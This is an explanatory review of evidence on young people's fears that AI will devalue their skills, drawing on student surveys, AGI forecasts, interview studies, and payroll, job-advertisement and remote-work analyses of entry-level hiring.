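Some students expect AI to match or exceed people at nearly everything, which is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) drew responses from 326 students in April 2024, 273 of whom passed a reading check. About 40% of those 273 expected AI to be more capable than humans "in almost all regards" within 30 years, as did about half of those who had taken a class on AI.

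The statement covered the next 30 years, so a 20-year-old who agreed could have expected AI to overtake people at any time up to the age of 50. Computer science students were over-represented in the sample. The survey is also more than two and a half years old, and AI has improved so much since then that the answers may no longer describe current students, even at Harvard.

Few published accounts describe students who left university because they expected AGI soon. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left, fearing that "I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Blair's fear was of human extinction, which differs from the fear that a degree will lose its value. Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

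Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who co-wrote the Harvard survey, said in the same article that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". This argument only works if the student can get a similar job without the degree and is right about the date. A student who leaves college and is wrong may spend 40 years in the labour market without a qualification, while staying by mistake would lose them at most a few years' pay.

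Others have thought about changing course without doing so. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 was "highly considering" dropping out or changing subject. Existing AI already made the student worry about competition for jobs, and a doctorate would take until at least 2031. One commenter strongly advised almost anyone who wanted a high-impact career against dropping out. Fortune (2025) reported that Avital Balwit, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote at 25 that "the next three years might be the last few years that I work", which was an expectation rather than a decision to quit.

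These four people are poor evidence about students in general. Only Blair is known to have left university over AGI, and all four worked on AI or were interested in its safety. Many more students say they have changed plans because of AI without expecting it to outdo humans at everything. In SurveyMonkey's poll, for instance, 10% said they had switched their field of study.

Some students may also leave college because AI offers them an opportunity. In November 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advised promising students to join AI laboratories before finishing their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told technology interns that four years was too long for college, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026). Students who take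 such advice may be confident of finding work, so a count of dropouts alone could not measure fear of being replaced by AI.

### Public forecasts and the length of a degree

In the best-known forecast about entry-level work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* recounts. The five years end in May 2030, when students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 are due to graduate. Amodei's "could", like General Assembly's, doesn't specify a probability. SHRM expects AI to transform many more jobs than it displaces, and estimates that 63% of US jobs have at least one non-technical barrier to displacement by automation.

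In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil forecast a slower change the same month. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosive acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

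A first-year student who agreed with Legg would expect minimal AGI well before graduation. One who agreed with Erdil could expect to work for about ten years first. But students can't tell from either date when employers will stop paying for a particular skill. Employers may take years to adopt a system that can do a job, while some skills could lose their value long before AI automates everything else.

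AI systems are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, times how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks.

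If that pace continued, task length would grow about a thousandfold over a three-year apprenticeship. Over a four-year degree it would grow about ten-thousandfold, to tasks that would take one person more than a century. Jobs don't consist of tasks like that, so the extrapolation stops being informative long before graduation. Many employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. Still, students who judge AI by what it can do in their first year are likely to underestimate what it will be able to do when they graduate.

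The public expects slower progress than specialists do, at least in software. In a survey launched in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. But in a 2018 survey reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than experts did, giving it a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. The questions differ, so the public may not have changed its mind, but young people's sense of timing could be wrong in either direction.

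Recent graduates have already seen how much AI can change during one degree. In *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are*, Furman (2026) reminded Harvard's class of 2026 that when they arrived in August 2022, GPT-3 was the most advanced public language model and they had probably never heard of it. ChatGPT was released during their first semester.

For someone starting a four-year degree, a survey question about the next two years covers only time spent studying, while a five-year question covers one year of work and a ten-year question covers six. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, a skill that pays an extra $10,000 a year after four years of training is worth about $9,000 today if it becomes worthless five years from now, $49,000 if that happens in ten years, and $113,000 if it happens in twenty. Most polls cannot show which of these outcomes a student expects.

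## What do young people say when they are interviewed?

Interviews can show why someone expects AI to devalue their skills and what they plan to do about it. Researchers usually talk to a few dozen volunteers, so the results can't establish how common these views are. Most volunteers so far have been computing students, who are training for some of the work AI does best.

For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, researchers recruited University of Toronto students with flyers and through other participants. They surveyed 28 students, interviewed 25 of them for about 15 minutes each, and sorted the answers into themes. Students rated their agreement with eight survey statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Agreement averaged 4.54 both for the statement about feeling stressed or anxious about career prospects because of AI and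 for the one about AI replacing their future roles.

The answers varied widely, so the near-midpoint average does not mean that most students were mildly anxious. On stress, 11 students chose 5 or higher, 12 chose exactly 4 and five chose 3 or lower. Fewer than half therefore reported anxiety, but those who did were mostly very anxious, since their answers must have averaged at least 5.8 for the overall average to reach 4.54. The share of anxious students among all Toronto computer science students may be lower still, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join a study about it, as the researchers acknowledge.

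Students gave several reasons for their anxiety. Some thought companies were using AI for work that junior developers used to do, and two undergraduates feared graduating without an internship. Two master's students who planned careers in AI worried about that field too, one because so many others were moving into it and the other because of layoffs. Six of the seven international students felt extra pressure because they needed a job to secure permanent residence in Canada.

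### Is the effort still worth it?

A first-year student in Toronto found their degree a lot of work, believed AI was replacing the entry-level jobs it led to, and wondered "is this even worth it?" *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar doubts among 19 undergraduates studying computing at four US universities. The study was about shame and guilt over using AI, but students raised fears about their careers when interviewers asked about future use. Computer science staff and student organisations advertised the study, and trained undergraduates conducted the interviews so that participants would speak freely. Four researchers coded the transcripts independently, then compared their readings.

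A fourth-year student said that some people decide they will never get a job, give up, and let AI do their work. A second-year said others just want the degree, because they expect to have AI to help them later anyway. The first group assumes that AI will take the jobs and the second that the jobs will survive but no longer require the skill, so studying seems pointless to both.

Hamilton and colleagues interpret these remarks using expectancy-value theory, in which people put effort into a task when they expect to succeed and value the result. A student who thinks AI will make programming worthless therefore has less reason to practise. The fear could then partly fulfil itself, because a student who studies less will know less at graduation and find it harder to get a job.

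But both students were describing other people, and nobody Hamilton and colleagues quote on this point admits to having given up. The students may have been right about their classmates, or they may have been repeating a common complaint about their generation.

### Other reasons to rely on AI

Students also rely on AI for reasons unrelated to the future of their skills. Several students in the interviews about shame and guilt decided to stop using it, then started again when a deadline approached. One felt too embarrassed to visit a professor's office hours and asked AI for help instead.

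Competition between students is another reason to use AI. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight South Korean students and recent graduates preparing for software careers, and six senior engineers. They recruited both groups through their own networks and analysed the interviews for themes. One student had tried to do assignments alone but gave in because classmates using ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores. The student feared falling behind other AI users, which is a reason to use AI even if programming keeps its value.

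The same student got equal grades in a machine learning course and a deep learning course, but felt much more growth in the machine learning course. The student said the deep learning course "just felt like I got better at using GPT". Yu and Moon did not test what anyone had learned, but the student's impression suggests that grades can hide a loss of learning.

Fear can also make students work harder. Some of the Toronto students avoided using AI to generate ideas because relying on it might make them easier to replace. All five first-year undergraduates thought learning basic programming still mattered, even though AI could easily do their programming assignments. Of the eight survey statements, the one about learning new skills in their field because of AI had the highest average, at 4.82. One student had chosen to specialise in AI only because it was changing the industry. Students like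 this are redirecting their effort, so spending less time on one skill would not show that they had stopped trying.

These interview studies make it plausible that fear reduces learning, but they can't show how often this happens or how much less students learn as a result. To test whether fear has this effect, researchers would have to measure students' expectations first, then track how they study, and later test them without AI, which none of these studies did.

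### Changing course

One first-year student in Hamilton and colleagues' study was interested in computer science but wondered whether to switch to information science or cybersecurity. In Toronto, average agreement with a statement about leaving or considering leaving a field of study because of AI was 3.21, below the midpoint. Agreement with a statement about feeling discouraged from particular roles or industries averaged 4.29, and 13 of the 25 interviewees had been put off software engineering or development. Most seem to have been choosing a different speciality rather than abandoning computing.

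The interviewees disagreed about which specialities were safe from AI. Five thought AI could replace game developers, while five others thought the art, music and storytelling in games made these developers harder to replace. One student had moved from software engineering towards cybersecurity because AI seemed worse at it, although the paper's review of earlier research lists cybersecurity as a field where AI has already displaced jobs. Another had added a physics major to work on quantum computing.

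Others look for work that depends on dealing with people. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) describes Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio who switched from business analytics to marketing because AI could easily automate the basic statistics and coding she was learning. She hopes to develop critical thinking and interpersonal skills instead. She is still keeping analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's degree in it.

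Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, is thinking of switching to studio art. Some advisers tell her that data scientists will be safe because they build AI models, but the job reports she reads suggest otherwise. She told the reporters that "if I'm going to be unemployed, I might as well do something I love".

Gecker and Sanders wrote about students who change their plans, so their examples can't show how many students do so. The examples do show that people with the same fear can respond differently, and that students may change majors out of resignation as well as to seek security.

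### When using AI changes expectations

Some students feel safe because AI makes mistakes, and one Toronto student thought it made too many to displace people. Another expected some short-term job losses but thought companies might later hire more people to build on the productivity gains.

Students in an introductory creative media course at a US university had a chance to test such beliefs in autumn 2023. For half the term, they wrote, coded and made images and sound with ordinary tools. They then repeated similar tasks with generative AI, while their teachers showed them how to write prompts and spot errors. Schotter, Kawas and colleagues (2025) invited the whole class to be interviewed, and *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* compares what nine volunteers said before the AI half and at the end of the course.

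Several students became less afraid during the course. One had been alarmed that IBM was holding back on hiring because of AI, but by the end believed that people kept the technology under control. Another was encouraged by how hard it was to get AI to produce the right result, but also leaned towards freelancing because they expected companies to push for more use of AI. Schotter and colleagues call this change "demystification", and found that the course had a neutral or positive effect on students' career expectations.

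One student had enjoyed programming since middle school but assumed she would fail every job interview. Once a chatbot could explain her errors step by step, she began to think a programming career was possible. Another student hoped AI would bring their coding up to a middling level and open up more jobs. But if AI does the same for everyone, employers may pay less for that level of skill.

The course may not be the only reason for the students' confidence. There was no comparison class, and one student drew confidence from that year's writers' strike. The interviewer also helped teach the class, so students may have played down their fears. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so a student who felt safe because it made mistakes then has less reason to feel safe now.

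A similar course a year later had a different effect on one student. Scalzer and Hunt (2025), in *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem*, interviewed 14 of 54 students four times during the autumn 2024 term. They chose two of the 14 to present in depth because their accounts were the most detailed and thought-provoking. Jay, an English student who hoped to write for a non-profit, began the term determined not to let a computer take his job. By the end he was "nervous to do any type of writing professionally".

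Jay preferred his own sentences to the AI's edits and decided he was a better writer than he had thought, but he was frightened by how quickly businesses were adopting AI for writing. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* proposes that students become afraid when they notice a gap between their work and AI's, but Jay was afraid even though the gap he saw was in his favour. A course that teaches students to find AI's flaws may therefore do little to reassure those who expect employers to accept AI's work despite them.

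The other student, Pat, at first avoided AI but later used it to "get all the right answers" in classes he considered unimportant. He admitted to learning less, but never worried about AI's effect on his plans to run a business. Jay grew more afraid of becoming obsolete, even though he limited himself to ten minutes of AI a day.

### People already in work

Young developers in their first jobs also worry that AI will keep them from acquiring expertise. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) analysed interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and making mistakes. One expected to "never" be as good a programmer as someone who had trained without it.

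Several participants thought employers now care less about whether a beginner can write code and more about whether they can judge it. Bastos and Ribeiro see a paradox, because developers used to acquire that judgement by writing the code that AI now writes for them. The participants tried to protect themselves by reviewing everything AI produced, refusing to use code they didn't understand, or practising without AI. Although nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

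Nearly all the interviewees thought it had become harder to get a first job. Two explicitly blamed AI, while three described a generally tight job market. Some were optimistic and expected to do more strategic work, so working in an occupation exposed to AI does not necessarily make people pessimistic.

*Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used written answers instead of interviews. It covered 121 software professionals in 26 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Two researchers coded the answers independently and then agreed on themes. Asked how AI had created concern, uncertainty or pressure about their careers, 55 people doubted that software careers would remain viable, 24 were unsure which expertise would keep its value, and 21 described obstacles to entering or advancing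 in the profession. Although the question was worded negatively, 29 saw AI as an opportunity. Only 32 of the 121 had two years' experience or less, and the paper does not report their answers separately.

Evidence from outside computing is thinner, but one very large study covers many occupations. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI system conducted in December 2025 with users of Claude, the company's chatbot, in 159 countries. A follow-up, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), reports that a fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement, and that early-career workers were much more likely to do so than senior ones. Of the early-career workers who mentioned who gained from their higher productivity, 60% said they themselves did, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

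These results seem to conflict with Quinnipiac's poll, in which Generation Z workers worried less than millennials about their own jobs. But Anthropic compared career stages rather than generations, and counted worries that people brought up themselves. Claude could infer career stage from only about half of the conversations. The sample also leaves out people who don't use Claude.

The best evidence about young people selling other skills comes from Bangladesh. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in mid-2025, recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Most were students, all had completed paid work, and 20 worked in design, media, marketing or writing. Hasan used a language model for a first round of coding the answers, then checked its coding against the transcripts.

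Sixteen of the 30 said AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those 16 thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or workers in other sectors. One web developer thought AI had badly hurt designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand, while seven of the Toronto students considered web and front-end development easy to replace. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) found a similar pattern among Chinese university students, with science and humanities students each worrying more about the other group's jobs.

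Experienced creative workers are often less confident. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), artists gave strongly negative answers about AI's effect on their income and career prospects. A few had benefited, including an illustrator and printmaker who gained customers looking for handmade work.

Some of the Bangladeshi freelancers had already seen their skills lose value. Sajjad Hossain, a 24-year-old student, moved from graphic design to academic writing because AI could do basic design tasks in two minutes. Freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for less than five dollars, but some now charged one dollar. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design templates and AI. Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices directly, so Hasan treats their accounts as evidence of how prices can fall, not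 of how often they do. One of the three, Israt Jahan, a marketer, said that clients offered her less because they could do the work with AI. Clients who believe this can push down the price of a skill even if AI would do the job badly.

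## Have entry-level jobs become scarcer because of AI?

US employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI is the main reason. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the pay records of millions of US workers. They found that total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It fell by about 2% among workers aged 22 to 25 but grew in every older age group.

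The totals say little about beginners, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the workers in these records.

### How researchers look for an effect

Young people's employment could have fallen since ChatGPT's release for many reasons, so most studies make two comparisons. First, they score occupations by exposure to AI and compare how young workers' employment has changed in more and less exposed occupations. A weak economy that hurts all young workers equally wouldn't widen the gap between the two groups. Then they make the same comparison for older workers, who should also lose jobs if the cause is a shrinking industry, such as banking. Job losses only among young workers in exposed occupations, and only after ChatGPT's release, would be consistent with an effect of AI.

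It would also fit anything else that hit the same workers at about the same time. Most jobs with high exposure scores are office jobs, which are easier to do from home and employ more graduates than other jobs. Employment in them also held up better during the pandemic. The starting date of November 2022 is another weakness. ChatGPT became famous almost overnight, but employers adopted AI gradually and the systems kept improving, so even a large effect need not have begun suddenly that month.

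The comparison can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a warehouse job. Employment is then one lower in an exposed occupation and one higher in a less exposed one, so the gap widens by two jobs even though the exposed occupation lost only one.

### Payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations therefore ended 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. About half of that shortfall is lost jobs, and the other half is missed growth.

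By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

The shortfall arose because employers have hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations since 2022. Over the same period, young workers already in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. This supports the fear of never getting a first job more than the fear of losing one. Starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure, so those hired were not accepting lower base pay. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations.

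The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users delegate a task or work on it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where delegation was common. Where delegation was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between occupations, their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use had no such link, and the link with delegation weakened steadily with workers' age. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. The fall was also steepest in the states where people used Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

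Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested other explanations. For firms they could follow from 2018, the table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
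| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Excluding technology firms or computing occupations made little difference to the gap, but accounting for education halved it. With all three adjustments, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why occupations full of graduates are losing young workers. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, AI is causing those losses, and the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed shrank while the least exposed grew.

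The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap than ADP's payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, the youngest workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged by about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points in the survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found exposed jobs at smaller or newer firms outside ADP's data.

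The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau also revised how it weights the survey in 2024, and without weights the overall gap is nearly 5 points. The 19% shortfall therefore applies to one large group of firms and probably overstates the loss across the economy.

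### Job advertisements

US advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026). The study covered 575,397 advertisements from roughly the year before and the year after the release. Junior jobs were those requiring three years' experience or less. The relative fall was larger than in other computing occupations, and there was no clear change in mechanical engineering, which also needs technical training but is less exposed to AI.

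Employers also began asking for more experience. The average requirement rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the third quarter of 2023. Westby and colleagues recalculated the average twice, once changing only the experience required under each job title and once changing only the mix of titles. Nearly all of the rise came from employers asking for more experience under the same titles, rather than advertising more senior ones. A graduate could therefore see as many advertisements for a "software engineer" as before and qualify for fewer of them.

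Learning about AI did not protect beginners from the fall in vacancies. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies requiring AI or machine-learning skills fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior vacancies requiring them fell by only 9%. In the remaining junior vacancies, employers emphasized communication and problem solving more than expected from earlier trends.

Junior vacancies fell almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, probably before many firms could have reorganised their work around it, which makes it harder to blame ChatGPT for the fall. Westby and colleagues also note that junior software vacancies were already falling relative to senior ones across industries from mid-2022, when technology hiring was cooling after a pandemic boom. Comparing junior with senior developers controls for a slump that affects both equally, but firms short of money may cut junior hiring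 first.

The result may not hold outside software either. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations in general, using data from the same company, Lightcast. They found that junior and senior vacancies had fallen at similar rates and that the decline began before ChatGPT, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026).

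Switzerland has seen a similar change over a longer period. The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters* describes an analysis by the recruitment portal Jobs.ch of 7.3 million advertisements on three job sites. Advertisements for career starters in 2025 were just under a third below their 2019 to 2022 average. In fields exposed to AI, such as administration, finance, marketing and IT, the share of junior jobs fell by 16% and the share of senior jobs rose by 26%.

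Jobs.ch does not claim that AI alone is responsible. The Swiss economy was cooling, and the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the slowdown from that of AI. It also covers only advertisements on these three sites, so it would miss employers who started recruiting beginners in other ways.

### Remote work

Many jobs that AI could do are also jobs that people can do from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners remotely, so the spread of remote work since 2020 could have made experienced recruits more attractive even without ChatGPT.

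Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of hires going to junior workers has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in all four countries. Occupations rank similarly for AI exposure and remote work, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom.

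When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure alone, they found that the junior share of hires fell 1.3 points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed. When they also accounted for remote work, the AI figure dropped to 0.4 points, while the remote work figure fell only from 1.7 to 1.4. In many of their tests, the remaining effect of AI was too small to distinguish from zero. Britain was a partial exception, since both AI and remote work predicted fewer junior hires there in one analysis.

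Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from beginners by about one percentage point more than similar firms that had not. They could not run the same test for AI because there was no equally broad record of which firms had adopted it.

The comparison may understate AI's role, because the measure of remote work comes from real job advertisements, whereas the main AI score is an estimate of what language models could do in 2023. A true cause can look less important than another factor if it is measured less precisely. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that random errors as large as the real differences in AI exposure would make remote work falsely appear responsible less than 5% of the time. But they simulated only random errors, and a score from 2023 could be systematically wrong about what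 employers use AI for now.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their payroll records, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found the decline in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. The two teams' results may differ because Lambert and Schindler took their hires from online profiles and judged seniority largely by job title, while the payroll records give each worker's age.

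Unemployment figures provide further evidence that remote work has made it harder for young graduates to find jobs. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, report that unemployment among US graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell slightly, from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise for young graduates came from occupations that people can do remotely, and the age gap persisted after they allowed for AI exposure. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the increase, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

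They also studied hiring at one large company, which hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed during the pandemic, then returned to hiring them when the offices reopened. But it kept choosing experienced workers for teams spread over several locations. This is good evidence that distance can discourage an employer from hiring beginners, since teams within the same company faced the same economy. It doesn't show how many other companies behave this way.

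Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate, documented tasks that machines can take over more easily. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a study in which firms that moved further towards remote work in the pandemic later mentioned AI slightly more often in their job advertisements. If this argument is right, some of the jobs lost to AI would have survived if offices had stayed as they were, and it makes less sense to divide the blame between remote work and AI.

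### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 occupational groups would be claiming benefits. In groups exposed to AI, this risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and then levelled off. If AI were the cause, the risk should have kept rising as more employers adopted it.

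Interest rates fit the timing better. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and unemployment risk in exposed groups followed those rates closely. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, AI exposure explained almost nothing more about the period after ChatGPT's release. They also list other possible causes, including a correction after technology firms overhired during the pandemic and a 2022 US tax change that made software development more expensive.

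These records are a weak test of what has happened to beginners. They cover workers of all ages, and people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell only among young workers, because of less hiring. That could leave the number of claims almost unchanged, so both teams may be right about the workers they studied. The same problem applies to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), which reports stable unemployment across exposure groups up to August 2025 and rising earnings in the more exposed ones.

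Frank and colleagues used the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people to study beginners. Even before ChatGPT's release, graduates from 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in the jobs most exposed to AI. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general, so the problem was not specific to AI.

The same profiles do suggest that the extra pay that went with a more exposed first job shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, although these salaries are a data company's estimates. After the release, however, graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills AI can perform found work slightly faster than others, and earned slightly more if they entered highly exposed occupations. If AI had made those skills worthless, they should have done worse. The effects are small, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways the profiles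 don't record. The data also stop at the end of 2024, so they can't show whether the advantage has lasted.

Payroll records help explain why the decline seems to start at different times. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, relative employment had dropped back to its 2018–19 level. It then fell by roughly another 17 points. The decline began before ChatGPT, but at first it only reversed a temporary gain. The end of the pandemic boom can't explain why relative employment then fell so far below its 2018–19 level.

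Interest rates don't easily explain this either, because they stopped rising and then fell while the gap was still widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result barely changed when they adjusted for interest rates. That adjustment is not decisive, because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

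### Firms that pay for AI

Another approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, instead of estimating which occupations AI could affect. Steele and Cruz summarise one such study, of nearly 22,000 firms, by the financial services company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. In the two years after they began paying for AI, the third of firms that spent the most on it per employee grew their workforce by 10.2%. Most of this growth was in entry-level roles, including sales and customer service. Firms that spent less saw no clear change.

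This doesn't establish that AI creates entry-level jobs. The high-spending firms paid only about $33 a month per employee, and Steele and Cruz consider that very little to have produced so much growth. Firms that are doing well can afford both more software and more staff. If they grow by taking customers from competitors, those competitors may be cutting jobs, and the study doesn't link those cuts to AI.

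By contrast, Frank and colleagues report that a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that advertised for generative AI specialists employed fewer junior workers from 2023 onwards than firms that did not. But junior employment had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022. Firms that hire AI specialists are also unusual, and probably include many of the technology companies that were cutting back anyway.

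One study identifies AI users by their chatbot subscriptions and the other by their hiring of AI specialists, but many firms that buy subscriptions never hire a specialist. A sales company that uses a chatbot to write emails might hire more beginners, while a software company that rebuilds its work around AI might hire fewer. A student can't use either study to predict how AI will affect employment in a particular occupation.

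### Can a young person look up a safe career?

Students can find AI exposure scores for hundreds of occupations online, but the scores often contradict each other. Steele and Cruz compared scores published since 2017, including their own, and found that many rank occupations very differently. The table gives the two most exposed occupations according to six of these scores.

| How the researchers scored occupations | Most exposed occupations |
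|---|---|
| Recorded use of Claude and ChatGPT (2026) | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |
| Ratings of tasks by an AI model (2024) | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| Survey ratings of the abilities a job needs (2021) | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| Overlap between tasks and AI patents (2020) | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
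| Suitability of tasks for machine learning (2018) | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Obstacles to automation, such as creativity and dexterity (2017) | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |

The scores rank jobs differently because they measure different things. Inventors patent industrial equipment more often than ways of using a chatbot, so a score based on patents puts wastewater treatment near the top. The 2017 score reflects earlier kinds of automation and rates low-paid jobs as the most exposed, while most newer scores rate well-paid jobs as more exposed. A student who followed the 2017 score might avoid routine office work and choose a profession that the newer scores rate as more exposed.

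Scores that use real conversations with AI need assumptions too. Steele and Cruz had no recorded Claude conversations for about 85% of the work tasks on their list. They assumed that AI could do 5% of each of these tasks, and up to 80% of the tasks that people brought to Claude most often. By their score, jobs that involve helping people are the most exposed broad type, partly because teachers use Claude to plan lessons, but planning lessons faster may not make teachers easier to replace.

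Steele and Cruz averaged five of the scores to give students a more reliable measure. Healthcare offered the most occupations with above-average pay and below-average exposure. Plumbers, carpenters and dental hygienists also did well on both. An average is less likely to depend on one odd assumption, but it can't correct a mistake that several scores share, such as underestimating how quickly AI or robots will improve.

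These disagreements matter more to students than to researchers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, and each time found that young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Misjudging a few occupations makes little difference to an average over hundreds, but a student usually trains for one. About 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. Choosing a less exposed occupation would have improved a beginner's odds of finding one that was adding young workers, but would have been far from a guarantee.

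### Size, timing and cause

The evidence for a loss of entry-level jobs is strongest in US professional, information and financial services, where both the payroll records and the national survey show it. The loss is much less certain for the economy as a whole. The weakness began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the gap in the payroll records was still widening in June 2026.

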